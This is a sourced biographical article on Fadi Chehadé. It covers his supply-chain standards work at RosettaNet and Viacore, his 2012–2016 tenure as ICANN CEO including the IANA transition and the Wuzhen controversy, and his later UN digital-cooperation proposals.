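# Fadi Chehadé: from technology entrepreneur to ICANN CEO and Ethos Capital

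## Background, education and the companies before ICANN

Fadi Chehadé, born in Beirut in 1962 to Egyptian parents, is a technology entrepreneur and executive who has spent most of his career in the United States. He founded companies that linked the computer systems of manufacturers, distributors and shops, and led RosettaNet, a non-profit consortium that wrote common standards for this kind of electronic trade. From 2012 to 2016 he was president and chief executive of ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers. He later advised the World Economic Forum and a United Nations panel, and co-founded Ethos Capital, a private equity firm that tried to buy the organisation that runs .org.

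### How internet names work

The Domain Name System (DNS) lets people use names such as example.org by turning them into the numerical addresses that computers use to find one another on the internet. When someone types the name, the computer sends a query to a resolver, a server that the internet provider usually runs. The resolver consults the root zone, the master directory of top-level domains, to find the servers for .org. Those servers direct it to the ones for example.org, which supply the address. The system works only if everyone relies on the same root zone. With two rival root zones, the same name could lead to different websites in different countries.

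A generic top-level domain, or gTLD, is a domain name ending that does not belong to any country, such as .com, .org or .shop. Each gTLD has a registry that keeps the master list of names under it. The public buys those names from registrars.

ICANN, a California non-profit, coordinates all this. The US Department of Commerce set it up in 1998, according to the 2015 Irish Times interview *Fadi Chehadé, overseer of the global internet piazza*. ICANN makes the rules for gTLDs and is responsible for the IANA functions, the technical work of maintaining the internet's central lists, including the root zone.

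ICANN makes its rules through multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society and users take part alongside governments. Anyone may attend its three public meetings a year and join its committees, and changes need broad agreement. The model appeals because the people who must carry out a decision help make it, but it is slow and leads to many quarrels, and not every government has accepted it. When ICANN picked Chehadé in 2012, it faced perennial calls for a larger United Nations role and still drew its authority from the US government, as Jesdanun (2012) noted in *Internet group picks little-known executive as CEO*.

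### From Beirut to Ingram Micro

Chehadé left Beirut during the civil war and arrived in Los Angeles in 1980, aged 18, with $482 and no English. He worked in restaurants before winning a scholarship to the Polytechnic Institute of New York, where he earned a computer science degree in 1985. He earned a master's in engineering management from Stanford in 1986. His employer, Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, paid for the master's.

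His first company, Nett Information Products, used Lotus Notes, a program for sharing documents and messages, to let firms work with their partners over private networks. Sources disagree on when it started. Jesdanun put it in the early 1990s, while ICANN's official biography, *Fadi Chehadé*, gives 1987. ICANNWiki's *Fadi Chehadé*, which draws on his LinkedIn page, lists the company as Connectica and gives 1988. Lotus released Notes only in December 1989, so the company was probably a few years old before it sold the service Jesdanun described. Ingram Micro, a large distributor of computer products, bought the company in 1996 and made Chehadé a vice president.

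### RosettaNet

A distributor like Ingram Micro bought from hundreds of manufacturers and sold to thousands of resellers. Each company had its own part numbers and its own definition of computer memory, and firms shipped monitors of the same size in different boxes, as Kerstetter (1998) reported in *E-com's Rosetta stone*. Two companies could connect their ordering systems only after settling these differences between themselves.

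Chehadé directed a project to connect Ingram Micro's computers with those of 3Com, a maker of networking equipment. Each company spent $600,000 on common product definitions and a shared catalogue. When the retail chain CompUSA ordered through 3Com's website, 3Com's computers automatically sent Ingram Micro's a shipping order. Ingram Micro then tried to connect a second company, but that company's definitions were completely different, and Ingram Micro faced paying for the same work again.

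In 1997 Chehadé and a colleague, Linda York, began touring the country to persuade the rest of the industry to agree on a single set of definitions. *Implementing an Industry e-Business Initiative*, by Intel employees O'Sullivan and Whitecar, describes the pitch Intel received. Late that year, an unnamed executive from a big distributor came to Intel and proposed a consortium of companies that together had more than half of the supply chain's revenue. Top executives of the member firms would sit on its board and commit in advance to using whatever standards the members voted through.

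The advance commitment was clever because a common ordering language is almost useless to the first firm that adopts it, so every firm has a reason to wait for the others. A promise from most of the market removes that reason. By April 1999 Chehadé could say that the board represented $400 billion of the industry's $700 billion in revenue, or about 57 per cent.

Rivals still had to agree to work together, and many saw their supply chains as a competitive advantage. Chehadé argued that they would keep that advantage even if they shared a common language. Intel had its own motive for cooperating. By late 1998 it was taking $1 billion a month in orders over the web, through a system that suited Intel but may well have made extra work for its customers, who also had to use every other supplier's system. Tweney (1999), in *RosettaNet decodes the long-lost secrets of internetworking*, attributed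 the cooperation mostly to fear of being left behind by faster firms. Dell and Gateway, which already sold successfully online, stayed out at first, though Dell had joined one of the boards by 2001.

RosettaNet was pitched in 1997, the year ICANN gives for its start. The founding companies had reached agreement by February 1998, according to Electrical Wholesaling's *A New Touchstone for E-Commerce*, and the consortium gave June 1998 as its launch date. That month, Ingram Micro announced that it was lending Chehadé and York to RosettaNet for two years, with Chehadé as chief executive and York as head of operations, under a 28-member board.

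Loans of this kind kept the consortium running. A company that wanted to help write the standards had to supply at least one full-time employee and keep paying their salary (Malakooty, 2005). Participants also agreed to charge no royalties on anything they invented there. Member companies voted on the standards, while boards of executives, one for each supply chain, set priorities and found the staff. ICANN calls RosettaNet a "multistakeholder company", which stretches the term, since RosettaNet's first board consisted of businesses and one US government purchasing agency, with no seat for civil society or ordinary users. Chehadé's work there does show experience in getting competitors to agree, and ICANN's chairman, Steve Crocker, cited that record when he defended the choice of a chief executive with little background in internet naming.

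### One purchase order, message by message

RosettaNet's standards had three layers. Dictionaries defined product and business terms, and an "implementation framework" set out how messages travelled securely over the internet. The top layer was the Partner Interface Processes (PIPs), which each specified the messages two companies exchanged to complete one business task. The messages used XML, a format that labels every item of data, so a "200" in an order would be marked "quantity". In the older system, electronic data interchange (EDI), the number might appear without a label, and only a specialist could tell whether it was a price or an order number.

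PIP 3A4, "Request Purchase Order", was among the most widely used. The code locates it in the catalogue: cluster 3 covers order management, segment A covers quotes and order entry, and this is process number 4. Suppose a computer maker wants 200 memory modules from a distributor. Following the transaction pattern that O'Sullivan and Whitecar set out, the exchange takes four messages:

1. The buyer's server takes the details from its purchasing system, fills in the standard form and sends the purchase order request.
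2. The seller's server returns a receipt. This confirms only that the message has arrived; the seller has not yet agreed to anything.
3. The seller's system checks the stock and the terms, and its server sends the substantive reply, which answers the order itself.
4. The buyer's server returns a receipt for that reply.

If the process fails, one side sends the other a failure notice using a separate PIP, 0A1, so that neither assumes an order went through when the other never processed it.

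In one pilot between a manufacturer and a components distributor, the time to answer an order fell from eight to ten hours to under 20 minutes, or to two hours when a person had to step in. These figures appear in *The Impact of Common E-Business Interfaces*, published in *Communications of the ACM*, but come from RosettaNet's own case study. The pilot took about six months to set up. A PIP governs only what passes between two companies, so each firm still had to connect the messages to its own stock, purchasing and accounting systems. O'Sullivan and Whitecar found that to be the harder part.

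### How widely firms used it

In April 1999 IBM and Microsoft completed the first test of a PIP, one for adding new products to a partner's catalogue. In the announcement by RosettaNet (1999), Chehadé predicted that it would save each company that used it an average of $1 million a year, and that the industry would possibly save $25 billion a year once PIPs were used everywhere.

Companies were slow to put RosettaNet's standards into use. More than 60 companies backed the consortium when Jennifer Hamilton, on loan from the disk-drive maker Quantum, succeeded Chehadé in February 2000, but RosettaNet (2000) described itself as still in its pilot phase. Some months later the members had finished 15 standards, and Hamilton knew of no firm with more than five trading partners connected. She told Computerworld, in *B2B XML Harder than Anticipated*, "It certainly is harder work than people anticipated."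 That October she reported that about 80 per cent of the companies on the boards had connected with partners, according to the news archive in Cover Pages' *RosettaNet*.

Singer (2002) reported in *RosettaNet* that more than 100 partners were using PIP 3A4 in live trade by September 2002. Three years later, Malakooty counted over 500 member companies and more than 90 PIPs. Malakooty also cited a report that 7,000 companies used the standards, but could not establish how many members did. Cost was a major obstacle to adoption. Implementing one PIP typically cost $20,000, down from an initial $50,000, and most companies adopted only a few. More than half of the installations were in Asia, where grants in Malaysia, for example, covered 50 to 70 per cent of the set-up cost.

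These counts suggest that the standard lasted in its own industry, though they don't measure the savings Chehadé had forecast. The software company MuleSoft still documents support for PIP 3A4 in its *RosettaNet Connector*.

RosettaNet merged with the Uniform Code Council, the barcode organisation that later became GS1 US, on 5 August 2002, according to the two organisations' *RosettaNet Merges With the Uniform Code Council* (2002). It became a subsidiary more than two years after Chehadé had left. Ethos Capital has dated RosettaNet's acquisition by the standards body GS1 to 2000, which is too early.

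### Viacore

Chehadé's next company was Viacore, which he founded with York and Tony Curwen, another Ingram Micro executive. It sold a way to avoid the difficulties that RosettaNet's members were having. ICANN dates the founding to 1999, and ICANNWiki to February 2000. According to a 2000 report in the Orange County Business Journal, *Viacore Expanding in Bid to Link Businesses, Suppliers*, the company had about five employees a year earlier, which favours 1999. Both dates could be right if Chehadé took over running the company when his term at RosettaNet ended.

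Even with a shared standard, every pair of companies had to build and test its own connection. If 100 companies all traded with one another, they would need 4,950 links (100 × 99 ÷ 2), but only 100 if each connected to a central hub. Viacore offered to be that hub for a fee. Its chief operating officer compared this to buying telephone service instead of running a cable to everyone you might call. Ingram Micro, its rival Tech Data and others invested $34.5 million in Viacore. Viacore's managers admitted that building a business on an unproven standard was risky.

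The network's openness failed first, though. Large customers objected that a hub open to everyone would reveal where they bought their parts. In late summer 2000, Viacore closed the network and began building private ones, each around a single big buyer. Chehadé called the original model "flawed" in Orange County Business Journal's *The investors in Viacore's latest round reflect its changing direction*. Ingram Micro and Tech Data did not invest in the next funding round, while Cisco, Dell, Hewlett-Packard and Intel supplied $43 million.

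Cisco, which makes networking equipment, also became Viacore's showcase customer. From June 2001 Viacore managed the orders, shipping notices and invoices passing through Cisco's supply hub, which used RosettaNet's PIPs. Chehadé said the flow reached 93 documents a second at times. eWeek's *Hub Links B2B Players* (2001) said his RosettaNet connection was undoubtedly one reason Cisco had chosen Viacore. It also quoted analysts who doubted that firms would ever fully agree on standards, or see enough benefit to give up working EDI systems. Viacore sold smaller suppliers a packaged connection for $1,040 a month, including installation.

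Chehadé had talked of taking Viacore public. Instead, IBM bought it in February 2006 for an undisclosed price and merged it into a supply-chain consulting practice, as Ferguson (2006) reported in *IBM Acquires Viacore*.

### IBM, CoreObjects and Vocado

Chehadé went to IBM with the company. He built a business there that managed data exchange for large clients, then spent a year in Dubai as general manager of IBM's technology services for the Middle East and North Africa. ICANNWiki lists him in the regional post for the whole period from 2006 to March 2009, but Jesdanun's account and ICANN's both suggest that he held the two jobs in succession. In April 2009 he became chief executive of CoreObjects, which developed software for other companies. It grew to more than 400 engineers before a larger firm, Symphony Services, acquired it. His deputy there was Akram Atallah, a friend from the boy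 scouts in Lebanon, who was already ICANN's chief operating officer when Chehadé arrived at ICANN. From October 2010 Chehadé ran Vocado, which sold administrative software to educational institutions, and he was still there when recruiters approached him about ICANN.

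## President and CEO of ICANN, 2012–2016

### The search and the reorganisation

ICANN's board began planning in September 2011 to replace its chief executive, Rod Beckstrom. It advertised the job in The Economist, among other places, and a recruitment firm, Odgers Berndtson, collected more than 100 applications. The firm interviewed 27 people, and a search committee then interviewed 16 of them by teleconference. Four remained by the start of April 2012, and according to ICANNWiki none of them had hands-on experience of ICANN. The board announced Chehadé's appointment in Prague on 22 June, and he took office on 14 September.

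Chehadé took over an organisation with very low morale and a combative attitude to outsiders, according to *With one bound he was free!*, an assessment Maria Farrell wrote for openDemocracy after he left. Farrell had worked for ICANN from 2003 to 2008. In January 2013, Chehadé complained to ICANN's non-commercial users that it had 29 websites and that newcomers with a problem had no idea whom to call. He said a new tracking system showed 509 projects under way, 107 of them under one manager, according to the transcript in ICANN's *NCSG Meeting with CEO* (2013). He also told them he was working "the start-up way, not the IBM way" and would make mistakes as a result.

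Chehadé gave two of his first senior appointments to people who had been shortlisted for his job. Tarek Kamel, an Egyptian who had led ICANN's Africa strategy, took charge of relations with governments, and Sally Costerton, who had run the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton in Europe, the Middle East and Asia, handled relations with all other groups. Akram Atallah, who had stood in as chief executive over the summer, returned to his role as chief operating officer.

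In February 2013 Chehadé announced new hubs in Singapore and Istanbul that would take over some of the authority of the Los Angeles headquarters. He planned to spend a third of the year in Singapore, according to the internet industry website CircleID. The Irish Times reported that ICANN's staff had grown from 125 to about 350 by October 2015, but Farrell put the total at almost 300 when Chehadé left. Supporters credited Chehadé with making ICANN more international, while critics objected that he had appointed many people he knew. Farrell wrote that ICANN's volunteers wondered whether all the new staff were doing essential work.

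### Hundreds of new domain endings

ICANN could afford the expansion largely because of the new gTLD programme, which it had started before Chehadé arrived. ICANN had invited organisations to apply for new domain endings and received more than 1,400 proposals, including .love, .music and .google, according to Wamda's *Lebanese-Egyptian Entrepreneur Fadi Chehade to Lead Internet Expansion as New ICANN CEO*. Until then, only a handful of gTLDs had been open to the general public. Each new one needed a registry, a contract with ICANN and working technical systems.

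Chehadé doubted that ICANN was ready to release new top-level domains. "Honestly, if it was up to me," he told registries and registrars in Amsterdam in January 2013, he would delay the release by at least a year. Murphy (2013), in *Chehade*, reported that Chehadé ruled out a delay in the same speech. He soon set 23 April 2013 as the date ICANN would be ready to recommend the first names for the root zone. The first new registries came online in 2014, in what ICANN calls the largest-ever expansion of the DNS. ICANN scheduled the next round for 2026.

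Because so many new registries were coming, ICANN also wanted to make their contracts easier to change. Under the existing terms, a change needed the approval of registries that paid two-thirds of all registry fees. In February 2013 ICANN proposed letting its board impose changes by a two-thirds vote. Atallah argued that 1,300 registries could no longer sit in one room and agree. Many registries called the proposal a power grab, but Chehadé signalled that he would not back down.

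### The strawman talks

ICANN is supposed to make its rules for gTLDs from the bottom up, through the Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), in which registries, registrars, commercial users and non-commercial users each have their own group. A working group drafts a policy, the public comments on it, and the GNSO's council votes before the proposal goes to ICANN's board. Staff then work out the practical details, a stage called implementation. Implementation does not need the same approval, so anyone who loses an argument over policy has a reason to raise it again as a question of implementation.

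In 2012 trademark owners worried about cybersquatters, people who register other companies' brands as domain names. ICANN had already agreed to set up a Trademark Clearinghouse, a database of verified trademarks. When a new gTLD opened, the owner of a listed mark would have 30 days to buy the matching name before anyone else could. For the first 60 days of general sales, anybody else who tried to register the name would see a warning, and the owner would get a notice if they went ahead.

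Trademark owners wanted more protection, and four members of Congress supported them. Chehadé replied on 19 September that the 60-day limit had resulted from years of community work and that ICANN could not extend it unilaterally. He added that protecting a trademark combined with a generic word might create rights that trademark law did not give.

In October the intellectual property and business groups sent ICANN eight demands. Chehadé invited them, along with registries, registrars and non-commercial users, to private meetings in Brussels and Los Angeles. The Brussels talks, on 1 and 2 November, addressed a stalemate over how to build the Clearinghouse, and CircleID's *Brussels Mandate* (2012) praised Chehadé as instrumental in the agreement. He personally ran all 14 hours of the Los Angeles talks, on 15 and 16 November, according to a participant's message, *Meeting to discuss TMCH Implementation*.

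They ended with a "strawman", a draft for discussion. It extended the warnings from 60 days to 90. Owners could pay for a second, simpler warning service, "Claims 2", for another six to 12 months. They could also add up to 50 variants of each trademark to the database, if a court or domain-name dispute panel had already found that someone had abused those variants. A bank could list its name followed by "password-reset", for example. In September, Chehadé had argued against both extending the warning period and protecting names that combined a trademark with another word.

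Robin Gross (2012), who chaired the non-commercial group and attended the first day, accepted parts of the strawman as implementation rather than new policy, such as giving 30 days' notice before early sales began. Gross objected that Claims 2 and the 50 variants were new policy, and that warnings exposed people to heavier penalties because a court would treat anyone who had seen one as a knowing infringer. Discussion of the strawman began many hours after the time set aside for policy, when some participants had left. At one point in the night, 12 commercial representatives and one non-commercial representative were on the telephone.

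Murphy (2012) reported in *Straw man proposed to settle trademark deadlock at secretive ICANN meeting* that outsiders could not listen in, and that attendees said ICANN had asked them not to tweet about the substance. Chehadé maintained that these were not policy-making meetings and that participants had looked only for common ground. Participants rejected the most far-reaching demand, which would have let owners block their trademarks across every new gTLD. But an informal meeting can shape policy without voting on it, because everyone else then starts from the draft it produces.

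Farrell, by then active in the non-commercial group, complained to ICANN's ombudsman. On 25 January 2013 Chehadé told the Amsterdam meeting, "I made one big mistake in the last few months." According to Domain Incite's *Industry man Chehade admits strawman "mistake"*, he had not understood that the trademark groups were taking "a second bite at the apple". Four days later he told the non-commercial users that he had not fully understood the process, though he still thought the issue important. In February he narrowed the admission again, saying in a video quoted by DelBianco (2013) that his mistake was in how he had convened the meetings and that the strawman was not "throwaway work".

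ICANN then dropped Claims 2 and encouraged the GNSO to keep working on a form of blocking, according to Mondaq's *Update on the New gTLD Trademark Clearinghouse Strawman Solution*. ICANN kept the 50 variants, so trademark owners still gained something from the talks, which Chehadé regretted calling.

### The end of US oversight

ICANN performed the IANA functions under a contract with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *US Government Begins Process to Give Up Control* (2014), the contract covered the root zone, the allocation of numerical addresses and the register of technical protocol settings. When a registry needed a change to its root zone entry, ICANN checked the request and NTIA authorised it. Verisign, which runs .com, then edited the root zone file under a separate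 agreement with NTIA.

NTIA called its role procedural, but one government still had to approve changes to a directory every country relied on. In Worth's *A Conversation With Fadi Chehadé*, Chehadé said some countries had told him they would set up their own root zones if US influence continued. ICANN had no legal power to stop them, or even to make root server operators add a new country's domain. The operators had added South Sudan's .ss voluntarily.

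The United States had always described its role as temporary. In 1998 the Commerce Department committed to handing management of the DNS to the private sector, but 15 years later it still held the contract.

In mid-2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, disclosed the agency's mass surveillance, whose targets included Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff. The US government denied that the surveillance had any bearing on how the internet's names were managed. Many other governments disagreed, and Chehadé said that presidents who had never thought about the subject began asking who ran the internet.

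On 28 September 2013, ICANN's board told Chehadé to start building a coalition on the future of internet governance. The board kept the resolution secret until 17 November, according to ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2013). By then Chehadé had taken two large steps under the resolution.

The first was the Montevideo Statement of 7 October, which Chehadé signed with the heads of nine other technical organisations, including the Internet Society and the five regional bodies that distribute IP addresses. It expressed strong concern about surveillance and called for "accelerating the globalization of ICANN and IANA functions", with all governments on an equal footing (W3C, *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation*, 2013). In *The core Internet institutions abandon the US Government*, Mueller (2013) saw a break with three decades of American dominance. The statement's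 wording was milder, since it did not mention the United States and "accelerating" implied that the change had already begun. Still, ICANN had publicly asked for more independence while working under a US contract.

Chehadé then flew to Brasília to see Rousseff, who had called at the United Nations for new international internet rules. On 9 October she announced that Brazil would host a summit of governments, industry, civil society and academics, as *Brazil to host Internet governance summit next year* (2013) reported. Rousseff later said the idea first came up at their meeting. The plan surprised many people in ICANN. Board member Chris Disspain explained that support for multistakeholder governance had weakened and that ICANN had no alternative to offer governments that wanted control, according to CircleID's *ICANN Explains "Brazil Meeting" Initiative* (2013).

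Only the US government could give up its own role. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to do so, and asked ICANN to bring the parties together to write a plan. The plan needed broad support and had to meet four conditions:

- strengthen multistakeholder governance;
- keep the DNS secure and stable;
- meet the needs of the people and organisations that used the IANA services;
- keep the internet open.

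NTIA also said it would reject any plan that replaced it with governments or an intergovernmental body. That ruled out a United Nations agency, which several governments had wanted. The existing contract ran until September 2015, and NTIA's role would not change while the plan was being developed.

Brazil's summit, NETmundial, met in São Paulo on 23 and 24 April. CircleID's *Beyond NETmundial* (2014) reported 1,480 participants from 97 countries, including remote participants. Chehadé was a co-chair, and ICANN contributed substantial funds, according to CircleID's *ICANN's Uncertain State 2014* (2014). The meeting agreed on principles and a roadmap for internet governance. It had no authority over the IANA contract, and the United States had announced its decision five weeks earlier. But NETmundial gave Brazil a public reason to back a model without government control. In *Opening Speech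 at 2014 NETmundial*, Rousseff (2014) welcomed the American announcement and called the multistakeholder model the best way to govern the internet, while insisting that governments have equal weight among themselves.

Volunteers from ICANN's community and the other technical organisations then spent two years writing the plan. ICANN (2021) lists two proposals, one to move the IANA work into a new ICANN subsidiary and one to give the community powers over ICANN itself, including the power to remove its directors. The second proposal mattered because the threat of losing the US contract had been one of the few outside checks on ICANN. The board sent both proposals to NTIA on 10 March 2016, Chehadé's last day as chief executive.

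The contract, which the government had extended by a year, expired at midnight on 30 September 2016. That afternoon, a judge in Texas had rejected an attempt by four state attorneys general to stop the transfer, Managing IP's *Domain name system transitions to private sector* reported. By then, Chehadé's successor, Göran Marby, was running ICANN.

Farrell argues that the sequence of these events is clear but their causes are not. No outsider has established who first proposed the transition, or whether it began as a goal or a bargaining chip. The Irish Times reported that President Obama at first opposed moving quickly, which suggests that pressure after Snowden, some of it organised by Chehadé, changed the timing. The 1998 commitment suggests that the United States might eventually have given up control without him. Farrell still considers Chehadé's role central, and credits his diplomacy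 with winning public support from an Indian minister and from Russian and Chinese representatives.

### Solo initiatives, Davos and an early exit

Chehadé's way of working lost him support inside ICANN. After Montevideo he promoted 1Net, a coalition meant to bring the technical organisations together with business and civil society. 1Net helped organise NETmundial. In November 2014 ICANN, Brazil's internet steering committee and the World Economic Forum announced the NETmundial Initiative, a platform for projects on problems such as privacy and child protection, which were outside ICANN's technical remit. Farrell called 1Net and the Initiative "solo-runs" that became unpopular with ICANN's community and its technical peers.

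One speaker quoted in DomainingAfrica's *Secret Board Resolution Paved Way In ICANN Transition agenda* called the board's secret resolution "a new low point". According to Corwin's *ICANN Internet Governance Initiatives Sanctioned by Secret September Board Resolution*, Chehadé told the GNSO's council in Buenos Aires that November that the board had authorised his moves. This answers the charge that he acted without authority, but not the complaint that an organisation built on open consultation had hidden the mandate from its own members. He defended the NETmundial Initiative by arguing that nobody was making policy on these wider problems and that someone else would fill the gap.

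Farrell also thought Chehadé had grown too fond of the World Economic Forum, whose yearly meeting in Davos brings together heads of companies and governments. At first he had been more critical. In January 2013 he came back from Davos complaining that its leaders were out of touch, and told ICANN's non-commercial users that he had spoken up there for ordinary internet users. Three years later the Forum announced that he would become senior adviser to its chairman, Klaus Schwab. Farrell attributed the change to a wish to get things done rather than vanity. Farrell also accused him of failing to confront the power of US corporate interests inside ICANN, but Farrell had filed the strawman complaint and so was not neutral on that point.

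In August 2014 the board renewed Chehadé's contract to June 2017 and raised his base salary from $560,000 to $630,000. Nine months later ICANN announced that he would leave in March 2016. Critics complained that he was leaving before his contract ended and the transition was complete. Chehadé told The Irish Times that he and the board had always agreed he would stay only as long as he was needed for the handover, and that he wanted some balance back in his life. ICANN said he would remain available to advise on the transition after he left. He had arranged to work with ABRY Partners, a private equity firm. Farrell judged that Chehadé left with most of the glory while others still had to win approval for the plan in Washington, but that he had been a success "by most objective measures".

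### The World Internet Conference

The sharpest dispute of Chehadé's tenure came in his last months, over his role in the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises in the town of Wuzhen. He spoke there for ICANN in December 2015. China's president, Xi Jinping, used the event to promote "cyber sovereignty", the idea that each state should control the internet within its borders. Xinhua's *High-level advisory committee established for World Internet Conference* (2015) then announced that Chehadé and Alibaba founder Jack Ma were co-chairs of a new committee to advise the organisers, and that it had held its first meeting in Wuzhen.

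In CircleID's *ICANN Hugs China Multilateral Internet Governance Initiative* (2016), the lawyer Philip Corwin objected that Chehadé had accepted the role on a trip that ICANN was paying for and had not told its board before China's announcement. This is partly consistent with *Follow-up from the Word Internet Conference in China* (2015), in which Tonkin, a board member, wrote that the organisers made their announcement after the conference and that Chehadé then briefed the board on a call.

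On 4 February 2016 three Republican senators, Ted Cruz, James Lankford and Mike Lee, wrote to Chehadé to ask about a possible conflict of interest. Cruz was a prominent opponent of the IANA transition. The next day Chehadé told an ICANN audience that the letter was about politics, but promised full answers. In ICANN's formal reply of 19 February, he said that he would serve in a personal capacity after leaving ICANN, without pay, though the conference would cover his travel. He planned to use the role to argue for a single, open internet. The committee would also include executives from Microsoft and Nokia and a former US homeland security official.

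The senators had asked Chehadé for a yes or no answer on whether the committee had met in Wuzhen. He wrote that his "first meeting as co-chair" would come later in the year, which did not answer the question. CircleID's *ICANN CEO Fadi Chehade is Misleading the US Senate, Says Sen. Cruz* (2016) reported that Cruz pointed to the Chinese account of a first meeting in December and accused Chehadé of misleading the Senate.

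The Internet Governance Project, a research group that supports multistakeholder governance, favoured engagement with China. It noted that other respected figures had joined the committee, including the head of the Asia-Pacific address registry, but thought Chehadé and the others were all mistaken. It argued that China already took part in bodies such as ICANN, where outsiders could make the case for an open internet on better terms, while advising the Wuzhen organisers lent respectability to a government campaign for state control. Chehadé's assurances about pay and timing did not answer this objection, because his name could help the conference even if he gained nothing from it.

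In April, after Chehadé had left, the senators sent their questions again, this time to ICANN's chairman, Steve Crocker. Crocker replied that working with China did not mean endorsing its policies, and that the board knew of no conflict of interest that called for further steps. He did not answer the factual questions about the committee and referred the senators to Chehadé's earlier letter (Murphy, 2016, *ICANN refuses to play Ted Cruz's game*).

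## Advice on digital cooperation and proposals for governing AI

### From Davos to the United Nations

After ICANN, Chehadé turned to digital problems outside its remit, such as privacy and online safety. When his term ended in March 2016, he became a senior advisor to the World Economic Forum, a move ITRealms' *Fadi Chehade to join WEF as senior advisor* (2016) had reported in January. He held the post for two years, according to the World Governments Summit, and later joined the advisory board of the Forum's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution. League for Innovation's *Innovations 2017 Monday Keynote Fadi Chehadé Bio* (2017) describes his task as building networks of public and private institutions to deal with problems in the digital economy.

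In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, set up a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, with Chehadé among its 20 members. Its co-chairs were Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, who had also been named Chehadé's co-chair on the Wuzhen committee. The other members included Vint Cerf, a Google executive who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, and several government ministers. Panel members served in a personal capacity and met in person three times, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation*. The panel delivered its report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, on 10 June 2019.

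### Three models

The panel members agreed that governments, companies and civil society needed better ways to work together. They did not agree on a single design, so they proposed three, which appear in full in EuroDIG's *4.2 Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*.

The least disruptive proposal was "IGF Plus". The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a UN gathering where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy without deciding anything. IGF Plus would add a unit to connect the many groups working on the same issue, another to draft policies where rules were missing, and a help desk for countries that needed advice.

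The "digital commons architecture" was inspired by treaties on the sea and outer space. A lead organisation, such as a UN agency or an industry group, would run a programme on each subject, such as the use of AI in health. An annual meeting would collect the lessons and issue guidance.

The "distributed co-governance architecture" was the most ambitious. Engineers and other specialists already wrote the internet's technical rules in self-organised groups, at bodies such as ICANN. The panel proposed to extend that method to the whole digital economy, using three components:

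- **Digital cooperation networks** would each work on one issue for a limited time. Companies, governments, civil society groups, academics and engineers could all form or join one. A network would write norms, meaning rules or guidelines for that issue, and a plan for putting them into practice.
- **Network support platforms** would be permanent institutions that hosted the networks, helped them find members and supplied resources. They would have no say over who joined a network or what it wrote.
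- **A "network of networks"** would coordinate the rest loosely. It would hold an annual forum and run an exchange where people could find norms that others had written.

The networks would publish norms, and companies and governments would choose whether to use them. Nobody in this structure could enforce a norm, but a government could make it law and enforce it through its own courts and regulators. The panel separated writing norms from enforcing them to make the writing faster.

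### Chehadé's part in the co-governance model

The panel did not say who had proposed each model, but there is strong evidence that this one came from Chehadé. Early in 2019, before the panel reported, he and Nora Abusitta, a former ICANN senior vice president, published *Digital Norms* (Chehadé and Abusitta, 2019), which described the same three components under almost the same names. Some of the wording is nearly identical too, including the rule that platforms must not interfere in the networks' "work product or composition". According to the paper, the World Economic Forum had begun testing the design in late 2017, before the panel existed. Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, where Chehadé had been a fellow in 2017, credits the proposal to him in its introduction to the paper, also titled *Digital norms*. This does not prove that he drafted the panel's version, and other members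 may have changed it.

The paper explains the process in more detail than the panel did. Take hidden advertising aimed at children, one of the issues that Slaughter and Chehadé, in *A digitally networked world*, thought suitable for a network. (Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former head of policy planning at the US State Department, runs the think tank New America.) Under the paper's rules, the work would go roughly like this:

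1. The people concerned about the advertising define the problem and choose the most local level at which a norm would work, whether national, regional or international.
2. They agree on what the network should produce, and a host institution helps them recruit experts.
3. A core group of preferably no more than a dozen volunteers elects a chair and writes the norm. A larger group can see the drafts and comment at set times.
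4. Within about a year, the network publishes the norm with instructions, a way to check compliance and a procedure for settling disputes.
5. Advertisers decide whether to adopt it. If too few do, governments can use it as a blueprint for a law, which Slaughter and Chehadé called "only a last resort".

The panel left out the limit of a dozen experts and the one-year target. It added that governments could create networks themselves and that the networks would need special efforts to include developing countries and marginalised groups.

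The Forum's trial produced a safety norm for internet-connected industrial equipment in April 2018. Chehadé and Abusitta counted this as a success, but reported only that the experts had written the norm and that the Forum was promoting it. They did not say how many manufacturers had adopted it.

### Why the UN chose another model

People who saw the draft models in Geneva in April 2019 wanted to know who would pay for them and why they would work better than existing bodies. Someone also raised the danger of "land-grabs" by interested parties, according to Digital Watch's *Road-testing governance models with the Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019). The panel's representatives promised proposals for a trust fund.

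The Internet Governance Project found the idea of collecting norms interesting but saw no reason for anyone to join the networks or apply what the networks wrote. It warned that a bottom-up system recommended by the UN "might be dead upon arrival" and thought a research group could do the same job.

The objection about incentives is serious. Chehadé had faced the same problem at RosettaNet, where members promised in advance to use the standards, but the co-governance model required no such promise. Chehadé and Abusitta answered that moral and economic incentives "may prove sufficient" and that governments could step in if they were not. They didn't explain why a company would accept a norm that cost it money.

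The NRIs Task Force's *Consultations run across the National, Regional, Sub-Regional and Youth IGF Initiatives (NRIs)* (2020) reported a June 2020 survey in which 85 per cent of respondents preferred IGF Plus, 11 per cent co-governance and 4 per cent the digital commons. The survey drew only 111 responses and went out through the IGF's own national and regional branches, so a preference for IGF Plus was unsurprising. The Governments of Germany and the United Arab Emirates' *Options for the Future of Global Digital Cooperation* (2020), which reported on a wider consultation, also found by far the most support for IGF Plus, though many participants wanted to add the expert networks from co-governance. EuroDIG (2020) noted that most had little interest in a wholly new institution.

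Guterres supported improving the existing forum. His June 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation also said that member states were considering a trial of co-governance at the national or regional level.

### "Geeks, not governments"

In July 2020, Chehadé argued in *Keep the geeks in charge of the Internet* that engineers should control domain names and IP addresses, because a government that controlled them could split the internet or restrict what people did on it. He wrote that a group had tried to take over these identifiers at a UN conference in December 2012, and warned that authoritarian governments were trying again during the pandemic. As evidence, he cited a proposal at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, for a new standard for core network technology.

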